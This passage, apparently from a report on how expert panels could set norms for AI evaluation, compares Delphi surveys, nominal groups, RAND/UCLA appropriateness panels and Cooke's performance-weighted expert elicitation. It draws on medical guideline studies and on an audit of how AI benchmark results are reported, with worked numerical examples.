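| 55, 55, 52, 51 | 53 | Yes | No |
| 69, 69, 69, 49 | 64 | No | No |
| 80, 75, 60, 52 | 67 | Yes | Yes |

Two groups clearly support the practice in the first row, but most people in the other two do not. If "strong" is a separate label, the practice qualifies for it despite this split. If a practice must be broad before it can be strong, the first row gets neither label. The third row also gets neither, although its average is well above those of the first two rows, because one group is one point below the floor and three are just below the higher bar. Users of the guidance should look at the four scores rather than rely on the label.

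Scoring the groups separately can reveal low support within one group that is hidden by the pooled percentage most health panels use. Suppose the 121 participants were 60 academics and civil society members, 25 people from labs, 20 auditors and 16 from government bodies. (These sizes are invented.) If 57 of the academics and civil society members, 10 of the lab staff, 17 of the auditors and 12 of the officials support a practice, total support is 96 of 121, or 79%, which passes a 75% pooled threshold. But only 40% of the lab staff, who would have to carry out much of the work, support the practice, so it fails the 50% floor for each group.

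Chance plays a large part in close cases. Suppose each group has about 30 people, drawn at random from a larger community in which 55% support the practice. Each group would reach the 50% floor about 77% of the time, but all four would reach it only about 35% of the time. A practice with modest majority support in every community would therefore usually fail to count as broad. So narrowly missing consensus doesn't show that a practice is unpopular, and a second panel could well have passed it.

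A floor of 50% is well below the usual cut-offs in health panels. Under the organisers' rule, a practice could have broad consensus even if nearly half of every group withheld support. The rule detects opposition well when it is concentrated in one group, but poorly when it is spread evenly across all of them.

### Piloting and checks before a run

Panelists did not reach consensus on five practices. The groups also split over two steps before the main test, piloting it and carrying out checks that outsiders can verify. Both take more work than writing an explanation.

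The draft practice "Pilot the evaluation and calibrate baselines" combines two practices. Evaluators would try the test on a few chosen systems, look for scoring faults, check whether scores are already near the maximum, and select human, random or earlier-model baselines for comparison. A panellist who thinks baselines are essential but pilots are optional has no good way to rate this item, and it would be unclear from a low rating which half the panellists disliked.

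People may also have had different evaluations in mind. A pilot of an automated benchmark can take an afternoon, while a full pilot of the virus trial would have taken another eight weeks in the laboratory. A smaller pilot might still have helped by giving an early sign of how few beginners would complete the core tasks. The researchers could then have chosen an easier main outcome, which would have made any difference between the groups easier to see.

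The practice on checks before a run combines even more requirements. In the draft, evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods and decision rules, confirm that the questions and scoring code are ready, and record what result they expect. Registration matters most when there are many ways to analyse the data. Hong and colleagues, for example, monitored 22 steps in addition to their main outcome. Without a registered plan, a team could run such a trial, look at all the results, and present whichever comparison suited it as the main one.

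A lab testing an unreleased model can reasonably object that a public plan could reveal product details or show attackers what the lab is worried about. The draft list includes a partial solution elsewhere, which is for evaluators to publish a cryptographic hash of a private plan, a short string of characters computed from the text. When they later release the plan, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This keeps the plan secret during the test, but it doesn't reduce the extra work, and it only helps if the evaluators eventually release the plan.

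Some of the disagreement between groups may come from what each needs from a report. *Evaluation Cards* reports interviews with 12 technical and policy specialists from nine organisations. Nearly all the technical evaluators raised reproducibility, meaning whether somebody else could rerun the test. All the policy participants asked who had produced a result, and concerns about having enough documentation to interpret a score came mainly from them. Twelve interviews can't establish how 121 panellists voted, but they suggest that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about a practice because they would use the results differently.

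### How far current reports are from the guidance

*Evaluation Cards* also audits published evaluation results. The researchers built a platform that collects these results from other databases and leaderboards, and checked how much information came with each. The audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

The reproducibility check was very lenient. For an ordinary result, it required only the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, it also covered an evaluation plan and the limits placed on the run. It did not require the hardware or the random seed, which a close replication may also need.

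Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these fields. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent test lacked both the plan and the limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers' results included on average 0% of the basic fields, while outside evaluators' results included 16.6%.

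Results from other organisations rarely make up for missing settings. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party reported results. Among 181 sets of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure, 94 (52%) differed by more than the researchers' 5% cutoff. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the cutoff doesn't account for sampling variation. Without the settings, readers are unlikely to be able to tell chance from a real difference in method.

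The audit's figure for documentation deserves more caution. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 fields the researchers looked for, such as its goals, intended uses and known limitations. But most of that information reaches the platform through automatically generated summaries called benchmark cards, and the researchers had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably has no card, and its developers may have documented it well in a paper that the platform never processed. One of the fields that scored zero, whether a benchmark is still maintained, is a voluntary disclosure that the platform itself introduced, so its absence is not evidence of how careful developers have been.

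The same doubt applies less strongly to the temperature and output length. Some evaluators may have published these settings in an appendix that the leaderboards dropped, but the many people who see the score on a leaderboard do not see the settings there. The Delphi practice on keeping a record of each run covers these settings. Most evaluators could follow it with very little effort, since their software already needs the values to run.

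### Delphi panels in medical AI

Medical researchers have used Delphi panels on AI for longer, usually on narrower questions. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) covers how to score software that analyses images, such as software that outlines a tumour in a scan. More than 70 experts used a multi-stage Delphi process to produce a guide that helps users choose suitable measures based on a description of their problem, with warnings about each measure.

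A common measure, the Dice coefficient, shows why such a guide is useful. It is twice the number of pixels that the software's outline and the reference outline share, divided by the sum of the two outlines' pixel counts. If the software misses one pixel of a 400-pixel tumour, the score is 2 × 399 / (400 + 399), or 0.999. If it misses one pixel of a four-pixel tumour, the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 0.857. For very small tumours, the measure mostly reflects tiny differences at the edge, when a doctor may only want to know whether the software found the tumour at all.

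Readers can confirm this by checking the arithmetic, without relying on the experts. The experts' consensus adds a judgment about which of many such problems matter in practice and what to use instead.

A related group went further in *Current Validation Practice Undermines Surgical AI Development* (Reinke and colleagues, 2025). Ninety-one experts used a Delphi process to catalogue mistakes in testing AI on videos of operations. The researchers then reviewed published papers to see how common these mistakes were, and ran experiments on real surgical videos to see whether the mistakes changed the results. One mistake is to treat every frame of a video as independent. If a test uses 1,000 frames from each of 10 operations, and errors within an operation have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. In the experiments, ignoring the structure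 of the data greatly understated the uncertainty and could even change which algorithm ranked first.

This is a better design than stopping at the vote, because the experiments could check at least some of the panel's proposals about what could go wrong. Organisers of a general panel on AI evaluation could test some practices in the same way, for instance by rerunning published benchmarks with and without the recommended controls and counting how often the conclusion changed.

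Guidelines for reporting medical AI studies look more like Evals-Consensus. CONSORT-AI, published by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues in 2020, covers reports of clinical trials in which the treatment involves AI. The organisers began with 29 candidate items from a literature review and expert consultation. They then ran a two-stage Delphi survey of 103 people, held a two-day meeting of 31, and piloted the checklist with 34. This process produced 14 new items for the existing trial guideline. A pilot can reveal that people misunderstand an item, but not whether trials reported this way lead to better conclusions.

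TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, covers medical research on large language models. Its organisers used an expedited Delphi because the technology was moving fast, and produced 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Only 14 of the main items and 32 of the sub-items apply to every study, and the others depend on the study's design and the model's task. This modular structure could also help a single list for all AI evaluations, since rules about human participants are essential for a virus trial but irrelevant to a multiple-choice benchmark.

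| Exercise | Panel | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evals-Consensus | 121 people in four groups | Two Delphi rounds | 27 practices and 73 sub-items that reached consensus |
| *Metrics Reloaded* | More than 70 experts | Delphi with several stages | A guide to choosing measures for image analysis |
| Surgical AI study | 91 experts | Delphi with several stages, then a review and experiments | A catalogue of testing mistakes |
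| CONSORT-AI | 103 in the survey, 31 at the meeting | Two Delphi rounds, a meeting and a pilot | 14 reporting items |
| MIT risk study | 272 experts | Delphi | Priorities among AI risks |

The last study in the table, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has the largest panel. It asked 272 experts from around the world which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who is most responsible for addressing them. The risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The study sets no rules for testing, but it is relevant to deciding what to test first, which Evals-Consensus leaves open. Later events can show whether the panel correctly estimated how severe a risk would become, but not whether it was right about who should address it.

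## Nominal groups and rated panel meetings

Panellists answering a Delphi questionnaire cannot quickly find out what the others meant, for instance by a low rating for the Evals-Consensus item on pilots and baselines. They could easily clear this up in a meeting, but forceful speakers might then dominate, which Delphi's inventors wanted to prevent. The nominal group technique and the RAND/UCLA method both keep the meeting and add rules to limit this problem.

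### The nominal group technique

Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published the nominal group technique in 1971. The group is "nominal" because its members sit together but do part of the work alone. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) lists four stages: silent generation, round robin, clarification and voting. For example, an institute might invite six people to answer "What could make the result of an uplift study misleading?"

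First, everyone writes down their answers in silence. In an ordinary meeting, the first speaker often sets the topic, so ideas on other topics never come up. The leader's opinion can have the same effect. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues, 1998) cites several experiments in which groups came up with more options when their leader held back an opinion at the start. With silent writing, a junior scientist can put down "people in the comparison group might secretly use chatbots" before a well-known professor starts talking about sample sizes.

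Next, each person in turn reads out one idea, and the leader writes it where everyone can see it. They go around the table until nobody has anything left to add, saving debate for later. This format is meant to stop confident people from taking up most of the time and make it easier for shy people to mention an odd idea. Members can also build on what they have just heard.

The group then discusses the ideas one at a time, because an unstructured meeting can spend an hour on the first controversial point and never reach the others. The discussion also shows when members are using the same words differently. For example, one member might count an AI summary at the top of a search page as secret chatbot use, while another might not.

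Finally, the members vote privately by ranking or scoring the ideas, and the leader adds up the votes. In an ordinary committee, as Murphy and colleagues describe it, the chair usually sums up the discussion and proposes a group view, and outsiders can't tell how much pressure dissenters faced. A private vote lets people disagree with the chair, or with their boss, without repercussions.

These protections are only partial, because everyone knows who suggested what and who argued against it. Burton (1987) reported in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* that even slight negativity could significantly influence the final vote.

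The vote also produces a list of priorities, which may differ from the list of rules people accept. Suppose each of the six members gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. Three people put "secret chatbot use" first and the other three leave it out, so it gets nine points. "Too few participants" is second for four people and third for two, so it gets ten points and wins, although nobody ranked it first. The totals don't show whether the three who left out chatbot use thought it unimportant or just less urgent than their top three. An institute that wants to know which rules experts would support has to ask about each rule separately.

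### The RAND/UCLA method

In the RAND/UCLA method, panelists judge each item separately. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the mid-1980s because they suspected that some patients were having unnecessary operations while others weren't getting operations they needed. Clinical trials could not settle the matter because many procedures had none, and the trials that existed rarely covered the full variety of patients doctors see. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how to combine the available evidence with expert judgment.

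The organisers start with a literature review, so that all panellists have the same evidence. They also write a list of scenarios, each describing one kind of patient. One scenario in a study of heart operations described a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Organisers usually produce the list by combining every value of every variable, so it can run to hundreds or even thousands of scenarios, some of which may never occur in a real patient.

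The panel usually has 7 to 15 members. Working at home, they rate each scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They are asked to think of an average patient and an average doctor, and to ignore cost. A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist can't judge. This is a weakness because balanced evidence and ignorance call for different responses. Pioch, Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data*, had experts rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 9 and also offered the answer "I cannot make a statement".

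The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member gets a sheet showing their own ratings and the distribution of the whole panel's ratings, without names. A moderator steers the discussion toward the scenarios on which members differ and tries to find out why. Sometimes members have different patients in mind. In one example from the manual, the list had grouped patients with a negative stress test and patients with an inconclusive one. Panellists realised that they felt differently about the two, so they split the category. When there is a lone dissenter, the manual advises moderators to ask an open question about how to treat such a patient, rather than "Why did you rate this indication differently from everybody else?" After the discussion, each member rates the scenarios again individually.

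Members of a RAND/UCLA panel do not have to reach consensus. Fitch and colleagues object to the label "consensus method" because the aim is to detect whether experts agree. They regard the procedure as a modified Delphi and say that people sometimes mistake it for a nominal group, which starts without a list, whereas a RAND/UCLA panel starts with a finished one. Murphy and colleagues, however, class it as a modified nominal group.

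The biggest difference between the two procedures is who decides the content. Members of a nominal group supply the ideas themselves, while the organisers of a RAND/UCLA panel, as in most modern Delphi studies, draw up the initial list, which panellists can change at the meeting.

### When the ratings count as disagreement

The organisers sort scenarios by the median of the second ratings. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". But if the panel disagrees, the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median. Under the classic rule, a panel of nine disagrees when at least three panellists give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give one from 7 to 9.

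Suppose nine experts rate whether a developer should run a laboratory trial before releasing a certain kind of model, and their ratings are 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, and six of the nine clearly support a trial. But because the other three gave low ratings, the panel counts as disagreeing and the verdict is "uncertain".

The rule lets a minority of three veto the verdict, which a simple majority vote would not. A one-point change in one person's rating can also change the verdict. If one of the people who chose 3 had chosen 4, there would have been only two low ratings, and the trial would have counted as "appropriate".

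Researchers in Madrid devised a smoother rule, partly to deal with panels of other sizes. It uses the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, which here are 4.6 and 8, so the distance is 3.4. The panel is counted as disagreeing if this distance exceeds a limit, which rises as the midpoint of the two percentiles moves away from 5, the middle of the scale. Here the midpoint is 6.3, which is 1.3 away from 5, so the limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.3, or 4.3. The distance is below the limit, so the panel is not counted as disagreeing.

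| Rule | What the nine ratings show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Classic RAND/UCLA: at least three ratings of 1–3 and three of 7–9 count as disagreement | Three low, six high | Uncertain |
| Madrid rule: the spread must not exceed a limit | Spread 3.4, limit 4.3 | Appropriate |
| Pioch and colleagues: 20% or more outside the median's third of the scale counts as disagreement | 33% outside | Appropriate, but the panel discusses it again |
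| A common Delphi cut-off: at least 75% rate it 7–9 | 67% do | No consensus |

Cases like this one are rare. The Madrid researchers tested their rule on 5,566 scenarios from earlier panels. Only 21 counted as disagreement under the classic rule but not under theirs, and 75 counted as disagreement under theirs but not under the classic rule. Fitch and colleagues thought the new rule made more sense in such cases. The classic rule may still be better for an AI safety norm, because three experts out of nine who firmly oppose a costly trial could know something the other six don't. An "uncertain" rating gives readers a reason to find out what it is.

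### Would another panel reach the same verdicts?

A panel's ratings are of limited use as a norm if a second panel, chosen the same way, would have rated differently. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested this for coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy (removing the womb). They asked specialist societies to nominate experts and used stratified random sampling to form three nine-member panels for each procedure. The three panels independently rated the same scenarios.

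The heart panels agreed with one another on 94 to 96% of scenarios about whether the procedure was inappropriate. The hysterectomy panels agreed on 70 to 88%. The heart panels look far more reliable, but part of any agreement is due to chance, and the kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two panels each rate 1,000 scenarios, and each calls 50 of them inappropriate, but only 25 are on both lists. They disagree on the 50 scenarios that only one panel flagged and agree on the other 950, or 95%. If each had picked its 50 scenarios at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%, mostly because both would have left nearly everything unflagged. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. This describes their agreement better than 95% does, since each panel left out half of the scenarios on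 the other's list.

The kappas for identifying inappropriate procedures were 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels, so the two sets of panels were about equally consistent after correcting for chance. The heart panels were much more consistent about which procedures were necessary than about which were inappropriate, with a kappa of 0.83 for necessity. Shekelle and colleagues didn't assess necessity for hysterectomy.

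They then applied each panel's verdicts to patient records. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, so it could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. For necessary operations, the variation was 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may help to compare populations, but that doctors should not rely on them alone to decide how to treat individual patients.

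Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are more repeatable when there is strong evidence to extrapolate from, as there was for heart operations. The raw agreement fits this explanation, but the nearly equal kappas for inappropriate use don't. If the suggestion is right, panels on AI evaluation will probably have poor repeatability, because they have few trials to extrapolate from.

Other researchers have been more positive about the method. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, point out that the panels varied much less than individual doctors. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed the method and reached the conclusion in their title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*. Both teams have links to the method, since Coulter works at RAND and Shekelle is one of Lawson's co-authors. But their view is compatible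 with the 1998 results, because a panel can improve on individual judgment and still be too inconsistent to settle a particular case.

### Comparisons with Delphi

Whether a meeting does better than a Delphi panel seems to depend on the task. In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq ran one of the larger experiments, comparing 20 nominal groups, 20 Delphi groups and 20 ordinary discussion groups. Each group had to define the job of a student dormitory counsellor. The members were student residents, housing administrators, faculty and academic administrators, and the researchers trained the leaders of the nominal and discussion groups. According to Murphy and colleagues, the nominal and Delphi groups both did better than the discussion groups on the number of ideas and on a measure that combined this number with satisfaction, but they did not differ from each other.

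The inventors of the nominal group were testing their own technique, but it tied with Delphi, so they are less likely to have biased the test in its favour. A bigger limitation is that the experiment counted ideas without checking whether they were good. It is good evidence for using either method to list possible norms, but is little help in judging which norms are right.

Gustafson and colleagues (1973) compared individuals, discussion groups, Delphi groups and nominal groups on questions with a correct answer. People estimated how likely it was that somebody of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. According to *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978), the nominal groups were more accurate than the Delphi groups, which did no better than separate individuals or discussion groups. Second estimates after feedback were no better than the first and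 sometimes worse.

Boje and Murnighan then got the opposite result with two questions adapted from that experiment and two from an almanac. They assigned 324 students, in groups of 3, 7 or 11, to nominal groups, Delphi groups or individual work. For one question, students estimated how many of 100 people who each weigh 150 pounds would be men (about 81). Everyone made three estimates, and the researchers averaged each group's estimates instead of holding a vote. The nominal groups were significantly less accurate than both the Delphi groups and the averages of people who had worked alone. Group size made no difference.

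The nominal groups gave the worst answers, but their students rated their method highest for effectiveness and satisfaction. Confidence rose from one estimate to the next under every method, including in the nominal and Delphi groups, whose accuracy did not improve. An organiser who relied on feedback forms could therefore easily prefer nominal groups.

Other experiments don't settle the matter. Murphy and colleagues found three comparisons of nominal and Delphi groups on estimation and forecasting. One favoured nominal groups and two showed no difference. This fits the even record that Rowe and Wright found, though the two reviews draw on overlapping studies. Leape and colleagues asked nineteen surgeons in a Delphi panel and eleven in a RAND-style panel to estimate how much time and work various medical services take, then compared the ratings with a national survey. The first private ratings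 differed from the survey by 11.0% in the Delphi panel and 12.6% in the RAND-style panel. The difference rose to 15.2% after the Delphi panel received feedback and to 21.0% after the RAND-style panel met. Discussion seems to have moved the surgeons away from the survey, but there was only one panel of each kind. The survey was also a collection of individual opinions, so the panels may have moved closer to the truth while moving away from the survey.

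*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2006) is the comparison most relevant to norms, because its groups made the kind of judgment that goes into a guideline. The researchers divided 213 general practitioners and mental health professionals in England into four Delphi groups and four nominal groups. All participants first used a postal questionnaire to rate how appropriate antidepressants and three talking or behavioural therapies were for three conditions. The Delphi groups then received feedback by post and rated again, while the nominal groups received feedback, discussed it at a meeting and rated again in private. Despite their name, the nominal groups followed the RAND/UCLA pattern in practice.

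The nominal groups came closer to consensus than the Delphi groups. But they were already closer in the first round, before anyone had met, so discussion can't explain the whole difference. They also ended up more favourable to cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants, so the choice of method affected the content of the advice. Neither method was clearly closer to the research evidence (odds ratio 1.13, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.61).

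The Delphi groups were much more repeatable, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.89, compared with 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups. A discussion can go differently depending on who speaks and what they mention. Size may also have mattered, because a large panel's median moves less by chance. If the nominal groups had at most 15 members each, as Fitch and colleagues advise for a meeting, the Delphi groups must have averaged at least 38. Hutchings and colleagues recommended a hybrid to combine Delphi's reliability with the better understanding of disagreements that people gain from meeting.

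### Using these methods for AI evaluation norms

As far as their published accounts show, the AI workshops and meetings described earlier did not use private votes. The most similar method in medicine is the consensus conference, which the US National Institutes of Health began holding in 1977. A panel hears experts and the public for two days, then meets in private until it agrees on a statement. Coulter and colleagues say that the result is often the "lowest common denominator". The International Network's list of consensus areas is somewhat like this, since few evaluators would oppose its advice. Private ratings from 1 to 9 would have shown how far apart the members were on the questions they left open, such as whether evaluations should use risk models.

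The CONSORT-AI guideline used a Delphi survey followed by a meeting, which came closer to the hybrid that Hutchings and colleagues recommend. The survey collected a wide range of private opinions, and the meeting let participants clarify what the items meant.

A nominal group would suit the start of such a project, when the steering group would otherwise write the item list alone. It needs only a room, some paper and a leader who doesn't share their own views. Several small groups, such as one of laboratory scientists and one of benchmark designers, would probably produce a longer list than one group, and organisers could see which concerns the groups raised independently.

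The RAND/UCLA method would suit norms that depend on the circumstances. Suppose an institute wants to know when a model's developer should run a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues and when automated benchmarks are enough. It could write scenarios that vary four things: whether the model scores below, level with or above specialists on biology questions, whether anyone can download it, whether its safety classifiers are on, and whether an earlier version has been through a trial. That makes 24 scenarios (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). Those that combine a downloadable model with active classifiers may make little sense, since people who download a model can often remove its safeguards, and the panel could strike them out at the meeting.

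Experts would rate how useful a trial would be in each scenario, leaving cost aside, as medical panels do. Fitch and colleagues would involve a broader group in the separate decision about whether the information is worth eight weeks and a laboratory. The institute would also need to choose the panel carefully, because people who run laboratory trials may rate them more highly than others do, just as doctors tend to favour the procedures they perform. If the institute could afford a second panel, having it rate the same 24 scenarios would show which verdicts depend on who the panellists are.

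The verdicts would also go out of date quickly. Fitch and colleagues warn that criteria for heart procedures can become obsolete when a new device arrives, and they estimate that a new literature review alone takes six months or more. AI models can change a great deal in that time. But the institute could reuse the scenarios and ask the panel to rate them again whenever a new trial appeared. With only 24 scenarios, the private ratings would take each expert less than an hour, and the panel would need to meet only to discuss the scenarios it disagreed on.

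## Structured expert judgment and the weighting of experts by tested accuracy

Structured expert judgment asks experts to estimate quantities that somebody could measure, such as the percentage of beginners who will complete the core tasks of the virus trial with AI help. These estimates can turn out to be wrong, unlike a rating of 7 out of 9 for a laboratory trial's usefulness, which nobody can check against a true value. Experts also state how uncertain they are. The organisers then combine the answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

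*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) traces the approach to large engineering studies from 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Reactor Safety Study of that year broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Researchers have since used expert probabilities to estimate volcanic hazards, the burden of food-borne disease and the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise.

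The formula used to combine experts' estimates can greatly change the result. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that between 2% and 10% of beginners will succeed, and another is 90% sure that between 40% and 60% will. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 21% to 35%, a range that each expert gives at most a 10% chance. The usual method averages the probabilities instead, which puts about 45% on each expert's range and lets readers see the disagreement. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends of ranges tends to produce overconfident answers. In 18 of 33 studies, the result failed a standard test of accuracy.

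### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which weights experts by how well they do on a test.

For each quantity, an expert gives three values, called quantiles, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. The values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The experts answer both the organisers' real questions and a set of seed questions from the same field in this way. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

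The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall into the four intervals about as often as they should. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula, which in plain notation is:

calibration score = probability that X is at least 2N × I(s, p)

I(s, p) = the sum, over the four intervals, of s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the expected share. X is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. The score is a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" because engineers take "calibration" to mean that somebody is adjusting the experts' answers.

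Here are two experts who each answered ten seed questions:

| | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 45% | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 45% | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95% value | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| 2N × I(s, p) | | 0.89 | 27.25 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.000005 |

For Expert A, I is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), which is 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Expert B's ranges should have missed about one of the ten true answers, but they missed eight.

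The score depends heavily on the number of questions. An expert whose counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2 scores about 0.10, which would pass the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance, although their 90% ranges missed four answers out of ten. The same proportions over twenty questions give a score of 0.006. Organisers therefore can't compare scores between panels that answered different numbers of questions, and a fairly overconfident expert can pass a short test.

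The calibration score also does not penalise vagueness enough. An expert with ranges so wide that all ten answers fall inside them, five on each side of the middle value, still scores 0.55. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the organisers take the smallest span that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then sum p × ln(p / r) over the intervals, where p is the probability assigned to an interval and r is the fraction of the span it covers. The information score is the average of these sums over the seed questions.

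Suppose the span runs from 0 to 100. Expert A gives the values 20, 40 and 60, for an information score of 0.56. Expert B gives 38, 40 and 42, for a score of 2.58. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If these information scores were typical, A's product would be 0.83 × 0.56, or 0.46, and B's would be about 0.00001. A would get some 34,000 times as much weight as B, even though A's estimates are far less precise. Gaps this large are normal. In the 33 studies Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's.

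Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. To set the cutoff, the organisers score the combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and choose the cutoff that maximises the product of its calibration and information scores. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In a study of political violence that Calleo re-analysed, all 15 experts who had answered every seed question failed the calibration test, scoring below 0.001, yet the procedure gave 98.2% of the weight to one of them.

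Experts often score poorly. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. Calleo re-scored 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% scored below 0.05. These results are the best argument for testing experts, however organisers then use the scores.

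### The IDEA protocol and the Sheffield method

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion to the private estimates. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) classifies it as a hybrid because people exchange arguments but a formula produces the final answer.

1. Experts investigate the question and answer it alone. They give their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. One might say that 10% of beginners will succeed, that anything from 3% to 30% is plausible, and that they are 80% sure of this range.
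2. They see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator.
3. They estimate again in private.
4. The organisers aggregate the second estimates mathematically.

The protocol lets experts choose their own level of confidence because research suggests that this reduces overconfidence. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The experts do not have to reach agreement. The sequence is close to that of a RAND/UCLA panel, except that the experts estimate quantities instead of rating options. Organisers can combine the experts' final estimates using equal weights or weights based on their answers to seed questions.

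In the Sheffield method, or SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework), the experts again start with private estimates, which a facilitator shows to everyone. After a discussion, they settle as a group on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they don't have to pretend that they now hold the same view.

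SHELF lets the group weigh arguments as well as track records. If one member has seen an unpublished trial, the others can give that evidence a lot of weight, whereas the classical model would give that member the same weight on every question or adjust it only for how narrow their ranges were. But SHELF also brings back the social pressure of a meeting, and the group's answer may depend on how the facilitator runs it. Against the classical model, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a warning from Bolger and Rowe that assigning weights adds uncertainty of its own, which equal weights avoid.

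### Tests of performance weights against equal weights

Performance weights take extra work, so organisers need to know whether they give better answers than a simple average. In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 studies that had used the classical model. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them, and beat both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But Cooke and Goossens had measured success with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights, so the comparison favoured performance weights.

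In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, computed the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 9 of 14 by chance about 21% of the time.

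Cooke (2008) objected in *Response to discussants* that this test is biased. If an expert got one seed question badly wrong, removing it improves their record, so they gain weight precisely when the panel has to predict the answer to that question. The reverse happens to an expert who did well on it. This objection seems right, and the bias matters most when there are few seed questions.

Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each set in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. The probability of at least 20 wins by chance is about 0.005. Cooke gave it as 0.0012, which is the probability of at least 21. The evidence is still fairly strong, though the two comparisons from each study are not fully independent because they share the same experts.

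Other researchers got mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke also point to large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's values and the published ones. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of splitting the seed questions, which produced 75 million predictions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of them, but the splits reuse the same data many times, so the predictions are far from independent.

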